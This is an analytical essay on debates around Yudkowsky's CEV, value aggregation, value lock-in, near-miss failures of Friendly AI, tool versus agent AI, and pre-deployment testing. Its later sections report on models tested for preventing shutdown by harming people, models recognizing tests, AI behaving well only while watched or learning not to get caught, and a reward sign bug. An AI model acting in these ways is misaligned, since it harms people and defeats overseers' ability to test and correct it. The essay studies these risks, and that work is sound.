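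Under these rules, an AI would find too little agreement among Ann, Ben and Cal and would leave the choice to them rather than enforce their contradictory average. CEV also models how people would influence one another as they grew up together, so their answers might change before the AI combined them. Goetz's proof therefore doesn't apply to CEV as Yudkowsky described it, though it is a fair warning to anyone who wants to use an average as the missing formula.

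Averaging can help when people share a goal. Goetz noted that in machine learning, combining the predictions of many programs usually works better than relying on any one of them, and explained that those programs all have the same standard of success. An AI could reasonably pool people's guesses about which policy will reduce disease, but it can't use the same method to decide whether saving lives matters more than freedom.

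### What most people want

In the 2012 post, Goetz also claimed that most people alive think women should not have full rights and gay people should be killed or severely persecuted. He said these are values and that more information would not change them. Opponents of gay marriage, he said, don't base their objection on a long-range calculation of its effects. He argued that since such values horrify most LessWrong readers, those readers shouldn't be trying to preserve human values.

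He cited no surveys for the majorities, but the argument also works with large minorities. The main reply in the thread was that many of these people hold their views partly because they think a god commands them. If there is no such god, extrapolation would correct the mistake, and they might then give up the value. This weakens Goetz's example, but nobody knows how many people would change their minds. Some may have found religious reasons for a dislike they already had. One commenter feared that CEV would include a wish for many of his friends to be dead, and saw no reason to think that the people with that wish were less intelligent or less informed than he was. Another thought that people could coherently support traditional roles without endorsing malice toward those who don't fit them.

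Later writers are cautious about how much agreement better information would produce. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. It acknowledges that much moral disagreement is like this and that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, but it predicts only very limited convergence as a result. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* points out that agreement today may depend on people having little power. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty, but if they could remake the world, each might want things that the other would consider catastrophic.

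Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. The other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The majority would lose nothing by it, so it would pass. They might also vote to exclude the 20% altogether. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to prevent it with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. His possible safeguard was a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

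Goetz's argument gives LessWrong readers good reason to worry about CEV, but less reason to give up on human values, because their horror is also a human value. The question of which humans an AI should follow remains open.

### How much agreement is enough

One defender of CEV proposed in the thread that the AI extrapolate each living person's values separately, act only on what all the results have in common, and otherwise interfere as little as possible. Everyone could then support the project, since it would do nothing they would reject on reflection.

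An opponent replied that the AI would have almost nothing to do. If 80% of people wanted to kill the other 20%, and still would after extrapolation, there would be no consensus to stop them, so the AI would not intervene. The defender said that the wish to kill might rest on false beliefs, in which case the AI would intervene. If the wish didn't rest on false beliefs, he preferred an AI that did nothing to one that imposed the minority's values on the majority. The opponent thought a future like that wasn't worth fighting for.

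He also argued that an AI could not stay out of human affairs for long, because someone would build a second AI with less modest goals, and the first would have to stop it or become irrelevant. To last, the first AI would need to be a singleton, an agent powerful enough to keep any rival from taking control. It would then prevent other AIs from doing much good while allowing ordinary murder. Bill Hibbard had raised a related problem in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He thought that humanity's extrapolated wishes would probably fail to converge, in which case the AI would do nothing. He asked how such an AI would keep other people from building a superintelligence by other methods.

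If the threshold is lowered to 99%, the opponent said, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1% for fun and profit. If it is high enough to prevent this, a small group who think death is good for people could keep everyone else from becoming immortal. CEV can't be used to set the initial threshold, because it can't run without one.

Yudkowsky's rules handle the first case better than unanimity does. They require less agreement to prevent something than to cause it, and the 20% would have a strong, clear wish not to die, so the AI might well stop the killing. But in the same essay he demoted these rules to features of a nice place to live, which might not be in the AI's starting design. He had come to fear that they would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with a better procedure. The minority would lose its protection if a large enough majority could rewrite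 the procedure.

Another option is to give people separate worlds. A commenter on Goetz's yacht argument suggested dividing the universe into equal parts, one for each person's preferences, and letting the parts trade. In a later discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a participant similarly argued that the universe is big and that people's selfish preferences are mostly about their own lives. Separate worlds would settle many disputes over resources, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who wants there to be no torture anywhere, even in another galaxy. Yudkowsky added that the programmers would have to decide permanently what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. People could use a collective procedure to choose separate worlds later, but they couldn't go from separate worlds to a collective procedure.

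### Using only the builders' values

The opponent in the thread preferred to extrapolate the wishes of only a small group, including himself, who already agreed on much. Their combined wishes would be less likely to cancel out, and he thought such a project would attract more funding than one for all humanity. The defender answered that he would oppose the team, discourage its funders and "bomb your headquarters", because its success might leave some of his own values unfulfilled forever.

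The opponent said that he would have the same reason to attack the defender's project, since nobody can know in advance what humanity's CEV would be. He expected governments to fight over AI once they understood it, and advised anyone building one to work in absolute secrecy and launch as soon as possible. The defender thought it would be better for everyone to commit to cooperating, and suggested making all government and military matters public, which he considered easier than extrapolating anyone's volition. Hibbard also expected governments to step in. He wrote that if SI's project got ahead, the US government would take it over and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He said the government had threatened a Wisconsin professor in the same way for trying to patent an encryption device in 1977.

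Yudkowsky had chosen to include all of humanity's values partly to avoid such a fight. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who feared making a mistake, and asked what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same machine. They couldn't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen. The best advice they could expect him to take was to include everyone, and Yudkowsky thought he should follow that advice himself. This argument can persuade only people who doubt their own values enough to consider the thought experiment.

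A third commenter thought the choice mattered less. Decent people care about the rest of humanity, the commenter argued, so the CEV of a small, decent group would respect everyone else's wishes anyway, and a small group is easier to extrapolate. The opponent objected that if the two results would be nearly the same, the small group's CEV is no safer, and if it is safer, humanity's must contain something repugnant. The commenter could still say that extrapolating fewer people leaves less room for technical mistakes. But outsiders would have to trust the builders' goodwill, whereas including them in the procedure would give them a say.

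AI companies now have to make a version of this choice. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest evidence of it. They must do so within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. A model can therefore help two people who want incompatible things, such as rival candidates for the same job, without working out what humanity as a whole would prefer.

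That avoids the problem of combining everyone's values as long as many people use AI and none of them can use it to remake the world. When one person's request would hurt someone else, the model needs a rule for whose wishes prevail, and OpenAI sets the strictest of these rules itself. This is closer to the opponent's small group than to CEV, although the builders are limiting what other people can ask for, not extrapolating their own wishes. If a single system became powerful enough to stop all rivals, faithfulness to human intent would not settle whose intent it should follow.

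## Whether trying to build Friendly AI adds to the risk

A project like SI's could do harm by succeeding or by failing. Goetz thought a successful Friendly AI would hold the whole future to the values of present-day people. Karnofsky and some LessWrong users thought a failed attempt might be worse than no attempt.

### New kinds of value

Goetz made what he considered his most important objection in *The human problem*. He argued that present human values and qualia (felt experiences, such as the way red looks) are only the beginning of what could evolve in the universe. An AI that maximized them, or any other existing set of values, would stop this evolution, so nothing better could arise. People who write about the long-term future now call this value lock-in.

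His argument starts from how the AI describes the world. To score outcomes, the AI needs symbols for things like pleasure, friendship and knowledge. If the meanings of the symbols could drift, so could the AI's goals. A designer who wants to preserve human values therefore has to fix the meanings at the start and define every later symbol in terms of the original ones. But the symbols leave out fine sensory detail, so a new kind of experience might not show up in the AI's description at all, or only as an odd correlation between existing symbols. An AI without a theory of consciousness wouldn't look for the new experience, and if it found it anyway, the experience would add nothing to an outcome's score.

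Competition then eliminates interests that lower a mind's score, even if nobody dislikes them. Suppose, in an example that is not Goetz's, that beings with no sense of music had built such an AI, and that half of the minds in its care later develop a sense of music. If minds multiply in proportion to their scores, and time spent on music lowers a mind's score by 1%, then after 1,000 generations only about one mind in 23,000 will still care about music.

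The argument works well against an AI with a fixed list of values, but CEV has no such list. One commenter asked, "Better by which set of, ahem, values?" and added that if people value the evolution of values, an AI that maximizes what they value will take that into account. Another said that if Goetz could convince people that something was better than present human values, CEV would adopt it. This could work for a general wish to leave room for new experiences, which many people already share, but not for a particular experience that nobody has had, because nobody could argue for it.

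Yudkowsky had considered a similar complaint in *Value is Fragile*. He imagined someone who wanted the future to go its own way, free of the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". Yudkowsky had no problem with a civilization very unlike ours, but he thought a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. In one of his examples, an AI with all our values except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. If he is right, the love of novelty that Goetz wanted to protect is a human value, and there is no particular reason to expect evolution to keep it.

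### Leaving evolution alone

Goetz answered that he objected less to CEV if it went "one or two levels meta", so that it valued the process by which values evolve. But in that case, he said, it is hard to do better than leaving things alone, except to keep the ecosystem from collapsing. He cited John Holland, a pioneer of genetic algorithms, which are programs that search for good solutions by copying, mixing and mutating candidate solutions. Goetz said Holland's theorems show that evolution is an optimal search.

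A commenter linked to Holland's best-known result, the schema theorem, and said that it shows nothing of the kind. The theorem concerns patterns that many candidate solutions share. If *m* copies of a pattern exist now, the expected number in the next generation is at least

*m* × (*f* / *F*) × (1 − *d*)

where *f* is the average fitness of the candidates that have the pattern, *F* is the average fitness of all candidates, and *d* is an upper limit on the chance that mixing or mutation breaks the pattern. Ten copies of a pattern with 20% more fitness than average and a 5% risk of breaking should become at least 11.4. That describes how good patterns spread, but it doesn't compare this kind of search with any other.

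Goetz replied that he meant the whole argument of three chapters, of which the schema theorem is only one part. Holland treats the search as a gambling problem. A player who doesn't know which of two slot machines pays better has to divide a limited number of plays between them, and Holland worked out how quickly the plays should shift toward the machine that seems better. Goetz said that genetic algorithms approach the optimal division, for a specific definition of "optimal" that is hard to extract from the book. He conceded that the result has no bearing on other search methods.

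With that concession, the theorems no longer support leaving evolution alone, since a Friendly AI could search in some other way. More basically, Holland's results assume a payoff, and in nature the payoff is surviving offspring. A cruel value that helps its holders multiply would spread just as a pattern with high fitness does. Holland's gambler also gets many plays, which a civilization with only one history does not.

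Wei Dai asked Goetz to compare a future in which a world government imposes universal birth control to limit population growth with one in which no such singleton exists. Different values would presumably evolve in each, and Dai asked whether Goetz considered them equally good and, if not, what criteria he was using. A defender of CEV said that one of the two must be closer to what CEV would choose, and that only a lack of computing power kept anyone from saying which. Another participant pointed out that computing power would not help without a criterion.

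Goetz has trouble with either answer. If all evolved futures are equally good, it's hard to see what is wrong with one in which an AI has frozen everyone's values, since that is also an outcome of history. If some are better, he needs a standard for judging them, which he has to take from the values he holds now. He could choose a broad standard, such as a wide variety of rich experiences, but an AI could follow that too. His objection would then be to giving an AI values that are too narrow, rather than to giving it values at all.

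Noninterference wouldn't reliably prevent lock-in, because if evolution and competition end with one group or machine in control of everything, its values stay in place, whatever they are. One commenter asked whether people shouldn't want exactly this from a Friendly AI, that it interfere as little as possible while keeping everything alive. Goetz's position, taken a little further, comes close to that view.

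### Near misses

SI expected someone to build an Unfriendly AI if nobody worked on Friendliness. On that view, a failed attempt makes nothing worse, because extinction was coming anyway. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a thread that Paul Crowley started, a commenter argued that failure could make things much worse. The commenter assigned a utility of zero to a universe without minds, such as one where an AI has turned everything into paperclips. An AI that is almost Friendly might instead keep people alive in conditions worse than nonexistence. The commenter thought that people aiming at Friendliness were more likely to build such an AI than people who ignored it.

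Trying to build a Friendly AI could add to the risk because the AI needs an accurate model of what people love and hate, and a small mistake can make it pursue what they hate. A machine with no concept of suffering is unlikely to set out to cause it. Another commenter wrote that the easiest way to build an evil AI is to try to build a Friendly one "and get the sign of something wrong".

This has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while OpenAI researchers were training a language model. The researchers had told human raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so with the sign reversed, the model learned to write such text fluently. The researchers were asleep while this happened. They noticed the problem when training had finished, and fixed the bug.

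How much near misses matter depends on how bad they would be. Suppose that without SI's work, there is a 1% chance of a good future and a 99% chance of extinction, and that SI's work raises the chance of a good future to 20% but adds a 1% chance of a hell. If a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the work is worth doing as long as the hell is less than 19 times as bad as the good future is good. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the thread offered real ones. The commenter who raised the problem also noted that the argument may apply too broadly, since almost anything that helps humanity survive also gives it more chances to end up in a terrible future.

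Will Newsome, another LessWrong user, was unsure which kind of project was more dangerous. He thought an attempted Friendly AI would probably have more stable goals and be better at ignoring outside pressure, which could make a bad outcome harder to escape than with a messier machine. One defender of SI replied that only a very specific kind of failure would be worse than extinction, but hoped a team would reconsider its plans if it came to believe near misses were likely.

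SI's leaders did not consider the matter settled. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a meeting with Karnofsky, SI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser said he wanted to know how many "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" lie close to Friendly ones in the space of possible designs. He expected to find out only by trying to build such systems. This is uncomfortable because it means starting the work before knowing whether it is too dangerous.

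### The alternatives to trying

The main answer to Objection 1 in Crowley's thread was that Friendliness is hard and a dedicated team might fail, but that "not trying as hard as you can" is worse because it almost certainly leads to an Unfriendly AI. This is convincing if those are the only two options, but Karnofsky thought there was another.

Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can take it or ask for another. He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but then summarizes the result for a person, including the likely consequences and other good options. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action. A very intelligent tool could help people design a Friendly agent later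 and safely test the agent's utility function before using it.

He expected SI to object that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that a programmer who ignored ordinary caution for the sake of power would also ignore Friendliness theory, since using it would slow the project down. He thought the right response was security measures to stop such people.

Muehlhauser replied to the whole critique in July 2012. He mostly agreed with Objection 1 and added further ways to fail. The AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what the world contains. The best researchers humanity can produce might not be smart enough. People who could build a Friendly AI might prefer one that made them king of the universe. The idea of Friendly AI might even be incoherent, because we don't yet have proof that an agent can stably optimize the world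 according to a set of preferences, as we do for general intelligence in the form of human brains.

Muehlhauser then argued that Objection 1 depends on the objection about tools. If tool AI is not a safer option, all that remains of Objection 1 is the claim that Friendliness theory can at best reduce the risk, which SI had always said. This reasoning is sound but ignores near misses, which could make an attempt harmful even if no tool is available. It also assumes that nobody can stop AI research. When a reader raised that possibility, Muehlhauser answered that a ban would be much harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, because bombs need rare material and heavy equipment while AI research needs "a few computers".

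Yudkowsky took up the tool proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought it sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. A real program would need to understand what the user wants, predict consequences, pick a plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan. Explaining the plan is harder than it looks. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as promised. Telling the tool to choose plans that people will understand and predictions that come true creates other problems. He borrowed a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will soon die, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

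Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would require much the same experts as a safe agent. He also pointed out that most software already acts without a person's approval. A car, for example, changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval.

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's estimate of more than 90% was too low if it assumed that SI would rely on a proof and nothing else. If Karnofsky was allowing for great care in choosing what to prove, and for error-catching methods like those in CEV, Yudkowsky wanted to know how anyone could be so sure of failure in advance. He thought human wishes were complicated, but not infinitely so. With two hundred years to work on the problem and "no penalty for guessing wrong", he would be fairly relaxed.

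Those conditions are demanding. Karnofsky objected that SI would have no second guess, and Dai objected that it wouldn't have decades. Yudkowsky said at the outset that he would address only one of Karnofsky's many subjects, and he mostly didn't answer the objection about the lack of experiments.

Karnofsky returned to that point in the comments, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. If someone had a usable approximation of AIXI, the program could calculate the best policy, print it using a fixed procedure that had no goal of its own, and answer questions about the policy's effects. People would read the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry out the policy by other means, and repeat. They would automate more only after many good results. He thought this would be better than working out a theory of Friendliness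 before any such machine existed.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody could read the printout. AIXI predicts its own sensory inputs by combining a huge number of programs, and people would have no idea which things in the world those programs represent. Its goals are also about its inputs, and nobody knew how to give it a goal about anything outside itself, even something as simple as a particular moving pattern in a toy universe. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could explain an alien plan without reasoning about what human readers would understand.

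That was a strong reply about AIXI but a weaker one about AI in general. The first very capable systems were language models, which companies sold mainly as chatbots that display text for a person to use, much closer to Karnofsky's picture than to SI's. But companies train these models partly on people's ratings, so readers' reactions shape how the models explain things, as Yudkowsky feared. And within a few years the same companies were selling the same models as agents that write and run code, browse the web and send email. Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. Muehlhauser had warned that six careful teams might build only tools and a seventh would build an agent, but the leading companies built agents themselves.

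Karnofsky responded differently to Muehlhauser's reply, saying that SI's mission had several possible versions and that the broader the mission, the more impressive the organization would have to be. This point concerned whether to fund SI and did not change their disagreement over Objection 1.

### Changes of mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky, who by then ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, published an account of how he had changed his mind on three issues. One was the risk from advanced AI, which he had come to consider much more important. This brought him much closer to SI's view of the danger, but it didn't commit him to SI's view of the remedy, since Objection 1 already assumed that AI could be catastrophic.

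MIRI has moved further. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that careful people should build advanced AI first. It compares AI researchers unfavorably with the operators of Chernobyl and argues that good intentions make no difference, because an AI does not get its preferences from "whoever's standing closest". It also says stopping might not be very hard, which reverses Muehlhauser's view of a ban. A ban has become easier to enforce, because the most capable models now need enormous data centers of specialized chips, which governments can find more easily than a few computers.

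MIRI thus came to accept something close to Karnofsky's conclusion that even a well-meaning team would probably fail. Dai thinks it should have seen this earlier. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he argued that MIRI's plan would have been bad even if the technical problem had been easy. He said the plan relied on MIRI's own untested theory of what morality is, and that a small team could never have become confident enough to justify a launch, so the plan was either pointless or reckless. He also argued that it would have given a few people power over the world without the consent of most of those affected, and that it encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

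Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took the other side, describing his case as about 75% his honest opinion. He said everyone already knew the plan was very bad, and that its defenders had always argued that every other plan was worse. In his view, a large international project would also depend on disputed philosophy, overlook hidden problems, and leave somebody with enormous power. He doubted that MIRI's intention to build an AI had inspired DeepMind, which used very different methods. He thought publicizing the danger may well have sped up AI development, but that doing so was a separate decision.

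Byrnes is right that a list of faults doesn't settle the matter without comparing the alternatives. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and meanwhile raise human intelligence, for example through embryo selection, so that more capable people could work on the problem. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses have advanced Unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI, and that more geniuses would probably speed up both.

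Later in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, another participant suggested that a team could try to solve the problem and not build anything if it failed. Dai didn't trust a small, secretive team to know that it had failed. He added that the world was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas were far from working, because if they had almost worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world. This version of the near-miss argument suggests that the attempt did little direct harm mainly because it never came close to succeeding.

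In another exchange, Dai listed the race to build Friendly AI among Yudkowsky's harmful influences on the field. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, strongly disagreed. By racing she meant working as fast as possible, not beating other people, and she saw no conflict between that and a ban on unsafe AI. She thought even the best regulation only buys time, so somebody eventually has to find a technical solution. Her critics answered that MIRI had kept its research closed and had not trusted anyone else to build Friendly AI. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on the field, asked whether the world would be better off if no competent, funded team had made a sustained attempt to solve the problem. The world probably wouldn't be better off, but research on how to control an AI is easier to defend than a plan to launch one.

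### Feedback in practice

AI companies release a new model every few months, test it before and after release, and change the training when they find something wrong. This differs from the single launch without prior experiments that Karnofsky feared. In January 2026 Jan Leike of Anthropic described one such cycle. An AI auditor puts a model in invented situations, such as one where it could prevent its imminent shutdown by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. A second AI judges the results. Anthropic added training data to stop models from taking harmful actions when they work as agents, and Leike reported that the measured rate of such actions was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

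This is the kind of correction Karnofsky wanted, but it depends on accurate tests. Leike himself called this way of measuring alignment very imperfect, and models have become better at recognizing tests. The improvement may be real, but a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could produce similar results.

Yudkowsky had described the general problem in the 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy published. He would trust the next draw from a barrel to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing if 1,000 draws had already succeeded and all the draws were independent and of the same kind. Running an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the world is different, because the run in the world doesn't come from the same barrel. He doubted that statistical testing could establish even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would work.

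Karnofsky later had similar doubts about tests. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), he gave four reasons why it may be hard to know whether safety research has succeeded. An AI may only have learned not to get caught. It may behave well while people are in control and differently once they are not, as King Lear's daughters did after he gave them his kingdom. Present systems may be too limited for researchers to learn much from them about more capable ones. And a much more capable AI may be unlike anything researchers have studied. He still favored experiments, but he no longer wrote as if experimenting first would prevent most of the danger.

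Training has a similar weakness. Good behavior a model learns in one kind of situation may not carry over to another, so a company can remove the failures its tests find and leave others nobody tested for.

Karnofsky's picture of a single launch without feedback is therefore wrong about how companies have built AI so far. It could still be right about the first system able to prevent people from correcting it. Lessons from earlier models would help only as far as they applied to that system, and people might not get the chance to fix a serious mistake in a later version. The OpenAI researchers whose model ran all night with its reward reversed could correct the sign in the morning because the model couldn't stop them.
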